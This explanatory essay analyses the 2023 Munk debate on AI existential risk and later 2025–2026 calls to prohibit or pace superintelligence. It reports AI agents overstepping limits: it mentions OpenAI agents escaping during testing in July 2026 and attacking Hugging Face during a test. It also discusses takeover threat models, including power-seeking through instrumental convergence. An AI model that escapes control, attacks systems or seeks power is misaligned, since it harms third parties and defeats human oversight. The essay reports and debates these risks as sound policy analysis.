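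*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement. The debate then moved to short rebuttals, about forty minutes of open discussion, and closing statements. Rudyard Griffiths, who chairs the series, moderated, and a clock showed the audience when to start clapping over a speaker who went over time.

An unsigned retrospective, *Munk debate on AI* (2025), quotes a line or two from each speaker. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* covers the whole evening, but it is a machine-made summary of the recording that often leaves speakers unnamed and calls LeCun "John". It gives the order of the arguments fairly well but is a poor source for quotations.

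### What the four believed beforehand

Griffiths interviewed each of the four speakers before the debate, and The Hub published the recordings. These interviews are the best evidence of what the speakers meant, because none of them had yet heard what the others would say on stage.

Tegmark described three routes to extinction: rogue AI, misuse, and a gradual loss of control in which companies, armies and governments hand over their decisions to AI because those that refuse lose to those that don't. Bengio put misuse first. He thought that once many people had access to machines smarter than themselves, somebody would almost certainly give one a disastrous instruction. He also feared losing control of the machines, since a machine with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself in existence. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself.

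LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and compared it to making jet engines reliable. He expected people to build human-level AI step by step, starting with systems that were much less clever than humans and that anyone could turn off. If nobody could make human-level AI safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". Mitchell thought existing systems had no desires or agency, and that language models lacked the understanding people get from having bodies and dealing with one another. She considered misuse the only plausible route to catastrophe, but she doubted that AI would add enough to the weapons people already have to cause one.

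Four of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument show where these views collide. (The other two concern the incentives to build such systems and the difficulty of aligning them.)

| Premise | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | Yes, perhaps very soon | Yes, in years or decades | Yes, with new designs | Not in the near future |
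| Some misaligned systems will seek power | Yes | Yes, because survival helps with most goals | No, designers will make them subservient | No, they don't want anything |
| This will grow until humanity permanently loses power | Yes, unless people act | It could | No, people will correct problems as they build | No, society has many layers of protection |
| That would be an existential catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Not disputed | Not disputed |

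Carlsmith's premises cover only the first of Tegmark's three routes. They leave out malicious users, the danger that Bengio put first and Mitchell took most seriously, so a sceptic who refuted Carlsmith's argument that night would still have had to answer Bengio's.

### Two reasons for voting no

LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team, but they could not both be right about the first premise. Mitchell was calm mainly because she thought such machines were a long way off. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, understood LeCun to think that human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, perhaps from his own research programme. If LeCun's work did succeed that soon, Mitchell's best argument would fail.

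This matters for anyone deciding how far to trust the joint conclusion. With invented figures, two sceptics might arrive at the same total like this:

| Sceptic | Chance that people build such AI soon | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it and trusts the engineers | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Thinks it remote | 3% | 30% | 0.9% |

If somebody then announced a working human-level machine, the first sceptic's total would rise to 1% and the second's to 30%. Mitchell's second figure might be much lower than this, because she also argued that a superintelligent machine would have the common sense to see that people don't want to die. But she and LeCun would still react very differently to the news, and audience members who voted no didn't have to say whose reason they had accepted.

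A speaker compared the panel to people in a boat. Bengio was warning of a waterfall, Mitchell doubted that there was one, and the third attitude was that they could work something out when they got closer. This third attitude is a recognisable but unkind sketch of LeCun's position. Von Wendt suspected that the split between Mitchell and LeCun had helped the sceptics, because LeCun looked moderate beside her. He called this highly speculative and had no evidence for it beyond his own impression.

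Byrnes, who agreed with Tegmark and Bengio, considered what might change each sceptic's mind. He thought the crux for LeCun was whether the design LeCun had in mind would produce obedient machines. Byrnes believed it would produce machines that pursued their own interests. If Byrnes is right, another of LeCun's arguments also fails. LeCun expected good people to stop bad people's AI with more powerful AI of their own, which they can't do if nobody knows how to build a powerful machine that obeys them.

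Byrnes hoped to persuade Mitchell that nobody should be 99% sure that a given kind of AI is more than thirty years away, and that thirty years is part of the foreseeable future. He pointed out that climate policy routinely looks further ahead. But Mitchell had not claimed 99% confidence, and Byrnes himself noted that she never said how long "foreseeable" was, so he was guessing at her view before arguing with it. His guess is reasonable given how firmly she spoke, though she had also told Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years.

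He also argued that something can be a serious risk without a tested mathematical model to prove it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching, nobody would wait for a model before worrying. The example is a good reply to a demand for formal proof but a weaker one to Mitchell, who doubted that there was any comparable evidence of danger from AI.

### "Not zero" and "negligible"

*Munk debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun as saying that the risk was "negligible". These conclusions need not conflict, since a one-in-a-billion risk would be both above zero and negligible.

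Tegmark defended a much weaker claim than the one he believed. Von Wendt's notes give Tegmark's estimate of the risk as above 10%, but according to Video Highlight, he said in his closing statement that a vote for the motion required only a probability above zero. By that standard, almost any technology poses an existential threat, and the sceptics lost when one of them admitted that the risk wasn't exactly zero. Setting the threshold so low may have been good tactics, but it meant asking the audience to vote on something that no one on stage denied.

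The real disagreement was about the size of the risk. LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping people out, which von Wendt recalls Tegmark putting at 1 in 100 million. A 10% risk is ten million times higher. The comparison is rough because the asteroid figure was Tegmark's and neither man seems to have specified a time period, but no choice of period would close such a gap. Tegmark kept asking his opponents for probabilities, and Mitchell declined to give one. Some listeners found his questions tiresome, but they were the quickest way to bring the disagreement into the open. He obscured it again when he talked about the risk being "not zero".

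The word "existential" also caused confusion. Mitchell told Griffiths that an existential risk was "something that's going to essentially kill off all of humanity", although he had just given her a definition that included a civilisation too damaged to recover. On stage, Griffiths introduced Bostrom's similar definition only after the openings and rebuttals, when all four debaters had already argued about whether AI posed such a threat.

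### Five ways of changing the subject

Byrnes listed five ways he thought the two sides had talked past each other. He did not quote the speakers, so his list is worth checking against what they said.

He first considered whether an estimate of the danger already accounts for the work people will do to prevent it. A fire chief thinks about fire all day because her work is the reason fires rarely burn down cities, while an outside observer might say that the problem is small. Similarly, someone could put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if nobody works on safety and at 1% if everybody does. LeCun answered "no" because he assumed people would do this work, while Bengio wanted people to admit the danger so that they would do it.

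Bengio told LeCun that his proposals for safe AI implied "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". This supports Byrnes, but Bengio also read too much into LeCun's concession, since a safety problem is not necessarily an existential threat. Somebody on stage soon objected that the motion was not about whether AI had problems. Bengio could have made his point more strongly by asking what would happen if a company built human-level AI without LeCun's safeguards.

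Byrnes also complained that everybody kept arguing about dates and language models, when the motion mentioned neither. He remarked that a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would obviously be an existential threat today. He is right about the motion, and Mitchell's case depended heavily on the phrase "in the near future". She said so openly, though, so she was making a narrower claim rather than misreading the motion.

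Byrnes was most critical of his own side here. He thought Bengio had come close to conceding that the worry makes sense only if superhuman AI is less than twenty years away. But Bengio had told Griffiths that "whether it's three years or 30 years", people needed to start work, because they had spent decades doing little about climate change. Byrnes did say he was unsure what Bengio believed. If Bengio gave the wrong impression, it was probably because he talked so much about how GPT-4 had surprised him.

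The third item was what Byrnes called "vibes", meaning associations that make one side seem respectable and the other foolish. Both sides used them, mostly alongside proper arguments. One test is whether an argument remains once the association is removed. Tegmark compared AI companies to tobacco companies to argue, correctly, that a firm's assurances about its own product are weak evidence. Mitchell compared calls to restrict AI with calls to halt vaccines because of unfounded fears. She was right that people shouldn't give up real benefits because of speculation, but whether the fears about AI were unfounded was the question before the audience. She also called the scenarios science fiction, which gave no argument against them, and a commenter on von Wendt's post compared them to nuclear weapons in the 1930s.

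Byrnes also complained that all four speakers, and Griffiths, shifted from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. The summary of the recording supports this. LeCun used part of his opening to argue for open-source AI. Tegmark wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before selling them, as drug makers must. The sceptics argued that nobody had shown a risk that would justify a moratorium. Someone could accept this and still think the risk is real, as Byrnes did. He put the chance of extinction within fifty years above 10% but was weakly against the proposed ban on large training runs. *Munk debate on AI* suggests that the organisers should have made policy the motion, for example by asking whether to slow research on more capable AI, which would at least have made it clear what a vote meant.

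Mitchell also said in her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts people from misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that this argument assumes the motion is false instead of showing it. But Mitchell had also argued that nobody had scientific evidence for the threat. She offered the harm of overstating the threat as a separate point, as Pinker did in his conversation with Russell, so she was not changing the question.

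### Misreadings on both sides

LeCun rejected the claim that "if the system is intelligent necessarily it will dominate". He brought up orangutans, as he had in 2019, and told Griffiths that the cleverest people are not usually those who want to lead. On stage he talked about baboons and chimpanzees. None of this answers Bengio's argument, which relied on instrumental convergence. LeCun should have recognized this, because he had restated instrumental convergence correctly in the Facebook thread.

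However, Bengio and Tegmark had partly encouraged his reading. Bengio had agreed with Griffiths that intelligence and power have gone together in history, and Tegmark had said that intelligence gives power. They meant that a clever machine would be *able* to dominate people, but a listener could easily take them to mean that it would *want* to.

The sceptics also replied to a weaker version of Tegmark's third route, in which people gradually hand their decisions to machines. They said that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their abilities. Tegmark was instead worried that a company with a human boss would lose to a company with a better artificial one. Mitchell did address this in her interview, where she said that AI would not become capable enough to take over such jobs in the near future.

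On misuse, LeCun answered the right question, but with a doubtful comparison. He pointed out that social networks now use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech, and argued that AI can therefore be the solution. But a network can miss one post in twenty and still do some good, whereas a single engineered virus that defenders miss could kill millions.

Tegmark and Bengio also misread people. In his interview, Bengio said that many experts, including LeCun, thought AI smarter than people "could come in just a few years". But LeCun had talked of decades in April, and on the day of the debate he told Griffiths that machines would not be taking over "anytime soon". LeCun may have accepted a few years as a bare possibility, but Bengio made him sound as if he supported the other side. LeCun in turn described Bengio as more worried about immediate threats than about AI taking over, which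 was only half of Bengio's position.

In an interview with Griffiths, Tegmark complained about "denialism", describing people who admit they have no idea when superhuman AI will come but are sure it is too far away to worry about. Neither of his opponents held this view. LeCun didn't think superhuman AI was especially far away, and Mitchell had given reasons for thinking that it was. In the same interview, Tegmark called superhuman AI "very imminent" because many people expected it within about two years, though on stage he asked everyone to be humble about such predictions.

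One of the concerned speakers called it naive to expect a smarter AI to care about people, and said that nobody would have benefited from a more intelligent Hitler. This was a good reply to Mitchell, who thought that a truly intelligent machine would see why it shouldn't solve climate change by killing everyone, because knowing what people want is different from caring about it, as discussed in the 2021 podcast. But it was a poor reply to LeCun, who expected machines to behave well because engineers would give them the right goals, not because the machines would be intelligent.

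An exchange about the burden of proof went better. LeCun said in his rebuttal that nobody could disprove the frightening scenarios, and somebody brought up the old example of a teapot orbiting among the planets, which nobody can disprove either. Bengio answered that there is no evidence for the teapot, while everyone can see machines becoming more intelligent. That answers the comparison directly and gives people a reason to investigate the danger, though it doesn't show that more intelligent machines will be dangerous. Tegmark went further and asked the sceptics for extraordinary evidence that AI is *not* a threat. It is sensible to ask this of a company that wants to sell a dangerous product, but in a debate the side proposing the motion normally has to make the case for it.

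Griffiths ended every interview by asking which of the other side's arguments the speaker found most credible. Mitchell named misuse. LeCun said he had thought a lot about how to design AI for safety. Tegmark said he was encouraged that more people were taking the risk seriously, and Bengio said regulation could reduce it, but neither named an argument against his own position. Although Griffiths had partly steered them by offering regulation as an example, they missed their best chance to show that they understood the case against them.

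### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of those who voted supported the motion and 33% opposed it. When asked a second question, 92% said they might change their minds, which Griffiths thought could be a record for the series. Von Wendt wrote that he would have been among the other 8%. When a reader scolded him for having a closed mind, he explained that he was willing to change his mind but didn't expect to. Members of the audience may have understood the question in either way, which makes the 92% hard to interpret.

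The voting system failed at the end. An audience member who commented on von Wendt's post said the page would not load. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, called the result a draw for the time being, and promised to email a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket. Von Wendt counted the hands of the people behind the stage and got nearly a tie, but they were a small group and there is no reason to think they were typical.

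Three accounts of the result then circulated:

- Von Wendt skipped to the end of the video and saw 61% to 39%. He did not say where the figure came from. It may have been an early count of the emailed ballots.
- A commenter later copied the final result from the organisers' page, which was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the swing as 3 points and the win to the sceptics.
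- Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a gain of 4 points for the sceptics, and so did the commenter, who put the extra point down to rounding.

Rounding could explain the difference between a 3-point drop and a 4-point drop. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the totals would round to 67% and 64%, and the change of 3.8 points would round to 4. Rounding can't explain 61%, so that figure must have come from a different or incomplete count.

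Whichever figure is right, the change was small. Suppose that 1,000 people voted each time and that the two sets of ballots were independent. The organisers' page doesn't say how many people voted, so this number is only an assumption. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is then:

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021

A 3-point change is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. This is only a rough guide, because many of the same people must have voted both times, so the ballots weren't independent.

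A bigger problem is that supporters and opponents may have answered the email at different rates. If 670 of 1,000 people support the motion, nobody changes their mind, and 35% of supporters and 40% of opponents fill in the emailed ballot, the organisers receive about 235 votes for the motion and 132 against it. That is 64% to 36%, the same as the published result. Opponents might well have been a little keener to vote, for example because they were pleased with how the evening had gone, and the standard error would not account for that difference.

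The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) stated that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. But 3 points is the net change, which leaves out people whose switches in opposite directions cancelled out. Robert Wiblin, who later interviewed Bengio on his podcast, pointed out under von Wendt's post that the majority side has more people to lose. If 9% of each side had switched, about 60 of the 670 supporters would have become opponents and about 30 of the 330 opponents would have become supporters. The vote would still have ended at 64% to 36%, but three times as many people would have changed their minds as The Hub reported, and neither side would have been more persuasive than the other.

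The sceptics won under the debate's rules, even though nearly two thirds of the voters still rejected their position. The result is weak evidence that the debate changed anyone's mind.

### How listeners scored it

Von Wendt's post includes a table of each speaker's views on ten questions. It originally listed Bengio's probability of an existential risk from AI as 10–50%. Bengio wrote in the comments that this was his figure for superhuman AI, not for catastrophe. He had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. Von Wendt corrected the entry.

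The two probabilities can differ greatly. If superhuman AI has a 30% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if it arrives, the chance of both is 6%. Von Wendt admired Bengio and had watched the debate closely enough to tabulate it, but he still conflated two of Carlsmith's premises. If Bengio had not happened to read the post, people would probably have kept attributing the higher figure to him.

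The table seems to contain another mistake that nobody corrected. It lists LeCun as denying the orthogonality thesis because he thinks intelligence is generally beneficial. But he relied on the thesis in his favourite argument, which reassured people that a machine can be highly intelligent without any wish to dominate. He did think that giving people cleverer tools was good for them, but that claim is about tools and their users and doesn't conflict with the thesis.

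Von Wendt, who admitted to being "heavily biased", thought Tegmark and Bengio had much stronger arguments. One of his readers thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, and accused Tegmark of repeating straw men, appealing to authority and reversing the burden of proof. Yet this reader moved slightly closer to Bengio's view, because the sceptics had said only things the reader already knew and agreed with.

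*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a self-described sceptic about AI doom graded all four speakers. The commenter ranked Bengio first for staying calm, concentrating on misuse and admitting uncertainty. LeCun did better than the commenter expected but should have told the audience that his plan for controllable AI was speculative. Mitchell made some good points but seemed underprepared for the replies. The commenter called Tegmark "quite bad" for relying on authority and constantly asking for probabilities. The commenter also defended Mitchell against von Wendt's charge that she had been dismissive, since many researchers shared her doubts about AGI arriving soon. The fairest complaint was that none of the four tried to take a general audience through the research on what AI systems can and can't do, which was necessary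 to find out whether progress would continue.

The economist Joshua Gans attended the debate and wrote about it the next day in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*. He found none of the four debaters convincing because their arguments were too superficial. He opposed the motion before and after the debate, although LeCun had made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to fix the problems. He thought that Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realised, and the interviews partly support this. Both researchers took misuse more seriously than Hollywood-style robots, thought that current models were missing something important, and wanted regulation. They disagreed about whether AI would give a malicious person much that was new.

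Gans offered three reasons of his own, assuming for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligence. It would have little reason to start a damaging war with people when most of the universe's resources are elsewhere. It would also hesitate to improve itself, because a smarter successor might escape its control. And if superintelligences regularly destroyed the civilisations that made them, we might expect to see some of them spreading through space.

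The second reason is the most original, but it only gives people more time. The third is weak, as Gans partly admitted, because we haven't seen any friendly superintelligences either. While explaining the first, he suggested that the machine might use "some other control mechanisms" on people instead of killing them, and that we probably wouldn't notice. He meant this to be comforting, but the definition Griffiths had read out counts a permanent loss of control over our future as an existential catastrophe, so Gans's explanation for his no vote included an example of one.

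According to GZERO Media, Bengio later said in a podcast interview that people exaggerated the split among scientists, and that he and LeCun differed partly over the timeframe. Timeframe explains his disagreement with Mitchell better than his disagreement with LeCun. In 2023 his and LeCun's timeframes overlapped a good deal, but they disagreed about whether engineers would make the machines safe.

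### LeCun's five-year bet

LeCun made one checkable forecast. He told Griffiths that autoregressive language models would disappear "within five years." These models produce text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on the ones before it. He expected their replacements to be easier to control and able to reason and plan.

The five years end in June 2028. As of October 2026, language models are still the basis of the leading companies' main products, and far more people use them than in 2023. The forecast could still come true, but that looks much less likely than when he made it.

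LeCun's later statements make it harder to hold him to the date. At Davos in January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025), he argued that more advanced systems would probably replace language models within three to five years. That moved the latest date from June 2028 to January 2030. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 he described the models as useful tools but a "dead end" on the way to human-level AI. This is a different claim, because language models could stay in use for decades without ever matching people.

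Some of his reasons have also held up better than others. In 2023 he said that the models couldn't reason or plan. Many now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they work through tasks with many steps. In 2025 he still listed reasoning and planning among the abilities they lacked, and complained that they spend a fixed amount of computation on every response. That complaint fits models that answer immediately better than it fits models that can write thousands of words of working for a hard question and very few for an easy one. He could reply that this working is a clumsy imitation of reasoning. But his forecast was about whether companies would abandon the models, and they have less reason to do so if the imitation is good enough for customers.

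The forecast mattered to the debate because LeCun's confidence about safety depended on it. In the same answer, he said that language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if people reached human-level AI by making them bigger. He wasn't worried, because he thought they would never reach that level and he had a safer design in mind. He said of that design, "we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." Anyone who thinks that successors to today's language models will reach human level therefore can't take reassurance from LeCun, since he considered such machines unsafe.

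## Calls to prohibit or pace superintelligence, 2025 and 2026

The Munk motion was about whether AI is a threat, not what to do about it. Three later statements were calls for action. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a call to prohibit superintelligence. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help create ways to control the speed of AI development. About six weeks later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry had to slow down.

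Each text contains wording that would have answered some of the complaints from 2023. That wording seems to have prevented some misreadings, but several of the new misreadings came from the texts' supporters.

### What each text asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is about thirty words long, calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. In an accompanying paragraph, the institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

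The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is longer, but its request is smaller. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the whole text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time", and they ask the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The frontier means the most capable systems, and automated AI development means using AI to build better AI.

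In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees. He wanted companies to start improving their models more slowly right away, so that safety work could keep up.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | *Pacing the Frontier* | *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Slow the improvement of AI models |
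| Who should act | Not stated | The US government, with other countries | AI companies first, then democratic governments, then all governments |
| When | Now | Develop the tools now, and use them if necessary | Now |
| Not requested | A halt to AI in general, or a permanent ban | Any slowdown yet | A halt to training, or a ban on superintelligence |

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

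### "Ban" and "until"

The institute had dropped the pause letter's six-month limit and vague comparison with GPT-4. It also wrote that "innovative AI tools" could bring health and prosperity, which makes it harder to claim, as LeCun had suggested in 2023, that the institute wanted to stop all AI research.

Accounts of the proposal did not always preserve its conditions. Bloomberg's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), omits the "until." The article mentions scientific consensus, but its opening sentence describes a ban until people can *deploy* the technology safely, whereas the signatories wanted to prohibit its *development*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter called the proposal a "moratorium," which is closer because a moratorium is normally temporary.

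Still, people who expect the prohibition to last have a reason to, because the institute doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, and experts are far from one. If the pessimists in AI Impacts's latest survey keep their view, a temporary prohibition could last for decades.

The institute was also inconsistent about how much it was asking for. It wanted the list of signatures to show how many people "oppose a rush to superintelligence", but someone could oppose a rush without wanting a law against building it at all.

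### Ball against Tegmark, November 2025

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected to the statement and debated it with Tegmark. Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025) came out on 21 November, and the host, Liron Shapira, published a transcript. Ball argued roughly as follows:

1. A ban needs a law, and the law would have to define superintelligence.
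2. Any definition would probably cover useful systems too.
3. Nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it.
4. So a ban would leave this research to a specially approved group, and such a monopoly could be dangerous too.

Ball's example for the second premise was an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and is better at law and programming than anybody. He expected one by about 2030 and did not think it would threaten humanity. Such a system might not meet the institute's definition, which requires it to beat people at essentially *all* cognitive tasks. But a law would have to stop developers before they finished the system, when nobody could be sure which tasks it would master, so Ball's worry is reasonable.

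The third premise is his best point against the statement. He argued that the ban would obstruct the research needed to lift it, but did not claim that Tegmark wanted a permanent ban.

Tegmark did not answer this directly. He said that a law need not define superintelligence, because the government could set safety standards and require companies to show that their systems met them, as drug companies must. Ball replied that Tegmark was now proposing a licensing regime "instead of saying we should ban superintelligence". Ball was right that the proposal had changed. A drug company has already made a drug by the time it gets approval to sell it, whereas the institute's statement calls for a prohibition on development. Tegmark kept switching between that prohibition and a check before release. The difference matters for a system that might escape while its makers are still testing it, as OpenAI's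 agents did in July 2026.

Ball then misread the new proposal. He said regulators don't usually make companies prove a negative, such as that a plane won't crash. Tegmark wanted companies to estimate the risk and show that it was small. He gave the example of nuclear reactors, whose builders must show that a meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years.

Engineers can make such an estimate because they know how often the parts fail. If a reactor melts down only when two independent safety systems fail in the same year, and each has a 1% chance of failing that year, the risk is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Nobody has comparable figures for a superintelligence. A clever system might also defeat both safeguards in the same way, in which case multiplying their failure rates would badly understate the risk. Tegmark's reactor example doesn't show what a company could truthfully promise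 about a system that general, which is what Ball had asked.

Tegmark also misread Ball, telling him, "you feel still there should be nothing to prevent companies from deploying things". But Ball had said that companies can already be liable for recklessness and gross negligence, and he had worked on rules requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. He had also conceded that liability is a poor remedy for a disaster bigger than any company could pay for.

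Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans did not want to race to superintelligence was also misleading. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's own poll found 64% agreed with its position and 5% favoured the status quo. Tegmark seems to have counted everyone outside the 5% as on his side, including about 31% who had chosen neither.

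### A vague statement on purpose

Tegmark returned to the complaint that the statement was vague and called the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". He compared it to the campaign for laws against child pornography, in which people agreed on a ban before experts settled the legal definitions. He argued that a broad statement could create the political will for a law, which people like Ball could then write.

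Ball thought that many signatories had worries much less specific than Tegmark's. He argued that a regulator that had to satisfy them all might block a harmless system because it would eliminate jobs. Tegmark said "I totally agree" and described the signatories' different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders worried about workers becoming dependent on handouts, and some religious leaders objected to building a kind of god.

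The signatories of the pause letter had been just as divided. This time the differences among signatories could affect the law, because a rule written to prevent an AI takeover would be very different from one written to protect jobs. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. Ball doubted that a regulator with such broad powers would keep to a narrow role for long.

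Shapira thought Ball and Tegmark disagreed mainly about the probability of doom. Ball put it at about 0.01%, which Shapira repeated as 0.1%, and Tegmark put it above 90%. But Ball and Tegmark were estimating different things. Ball's estimate was for an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people, and he expected society to adapt as problems appeared. Tegmark was estimating the chance that people would lose control if companies could legally launch a superintelligence with no safety rules. He was fairly optimistic overall because he expected governments to intervene.

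Shapira predicted that the two would support similar policies if they both put the risk at, say, 25% or 40%. A rough calculation shows what this assumes. Let p be the chance of doom without regulation, r the share of that risk that regulation removes, and t the chance that regulation itself leads to something equally bad, such as tyranny. Regulation is worthwhile when:

pr > t

If r is one half and t is 1%, regulation is worthwhile for anyone who puts p above 2%. That fits Shapira's explanation. But Ball had also said that a licensing regime could easily make AI *less* safe. If so, r is negative and regulation isn't worthwhile at any value of p. The two men therefore had a second crux, whether regulation would reduce the danger, and neither spent much time on it.

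Ball later joined OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for how to do it "would be negligent". This is consistent with his earlier comment to Tegmark that he would be open to a milder text, depending on the details. The milder wording may not be the only reason he signed, since by then he had a new employer and AI had advanced a good deal.

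### Slower than what?

By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed the letter, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Reporters mostly described the request correctly. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories called for neither a stop nor a pause, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a framework "capable of throttling" AI development, rather than immediate throttling. Pluralsight's *What’s missing from Pacing the Frontier, the open letter about AI development* (2026) describes the request correctly in the body, but its subtitle wrongly says that the employees asked automated AI research "to slow down", and adds that it probably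 won't.

Some supporters made the same mistake. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blogger regretted missing the chance to sign and added that "we should pull back on the throttle a bit". Leo Gao of OpenAI, who did sign, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", but another OpenAI signatory said he did not favour stopping. A critic who thought the letter demanded an immediate slowdown could have got that impression from its signatories.

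Mowshowitz complained that many opponents began by ignoring the distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down. He did not quote any of them on that point, so readers can't check whether he described them fairly. He also claimed that the letter showed many employees were "terrified". Some may be, but a person could sign the letter without feeling that way, and Ball's comment sounds more like precaution than terror. Neel Nanda, another signatory, was glad that there was now a "consensus across labs". But by one count that Mowshowitz reprints, only 1,095 of about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams had signed, or roughly 4%, though they included many senior people.

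In September, a letter from state legislators, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on all frontier laboratories to "immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. The employees had also used the term "pacing", but they had asked the government to develop tools for later use.

Even people who want a slowdown now can mean different things by it. Suppose AI advanced by 10 points on some scale in 2025 and would advance by 30 in 2027 if companies went as fast as they could. Holding it to 20 would be a big sacrifice for the companies, but progress would still be twice as fast as in 2025. Sam Altman was comparing against the fastest possible pace when he said, in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, that progress would continue to be rapid but should be slower than it otherwise could be. A worried reader might easily take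 "slow down" to mean slower than today. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz traces many disagreements about pacing to different expectations of how fast AI would advance by default.

### Agreeing with Amodei about different things

Amodei tried to prevent his call for pacing from being misread as a call for a halt, writing that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman said much the same. Several news outlets reported this distinction. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* states that Amodei was not calling for a moratorium, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* states that he was not calling for an outright halt. A few articles are limited evidence, but they suggest that it helps to state plainly what one is not asking for.

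He called the attack on Hugging Face the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident". Outlook India described it as "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", although Hugging Face was the victim, and The Indian Express called it an "experiment". Readers of either account would have had trouble seeing why the incident worried him so much.

Dario Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. He appeared to agree with Amodei while rejecting his central request. Companies that improved their models as quickly as before but kept them private would not be slowing down in Amodei's sense. Withholding the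 models would also do little about his main fears. He was worried about AI speeding up research inside companies, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done so during a test, not after a public release.

Altman agreed more closely. He promised to match the commitment on evaluators but thought companies could start work on shared standards without waiting for new laws or an antitrust exemption, as he explained in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need government help, which is a real but fairly small disagreement.

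### Objections to the slowdown

President Trump rejected a significant slowdown on the grounds that the United States must not give up its lead over China. That objection addresses Amodei's request. Amodei had anticipated it by proposing to keep advanced chips from China and to protect American models from theft, but Trump could reasonably doubt that this would be enough. If American companies are nine months ahead and work at two thirds of their usual speed for a year, they make eight months' worth of progress while Chinese companies make twelve, so the lead falls to five months. The plan preserves the lead only if chip controls or an agreement slow China as well.

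Trump and Amodei were closer on policy than this exchange suggests. Amodei later wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, and he welcomed the administration's hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He has an interest in making his proposals look popular, but a president can want outside checks on AI companies and still oppose slowing them down.

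The Chinese newspaper Global Times objected to the same part of the plan from the other side. In a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, it describes the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers" and exclude China from global governance. The first charge is fair, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips. The second charge conflicts with the third step of his plan, seeking an agreement with governments such as China's.

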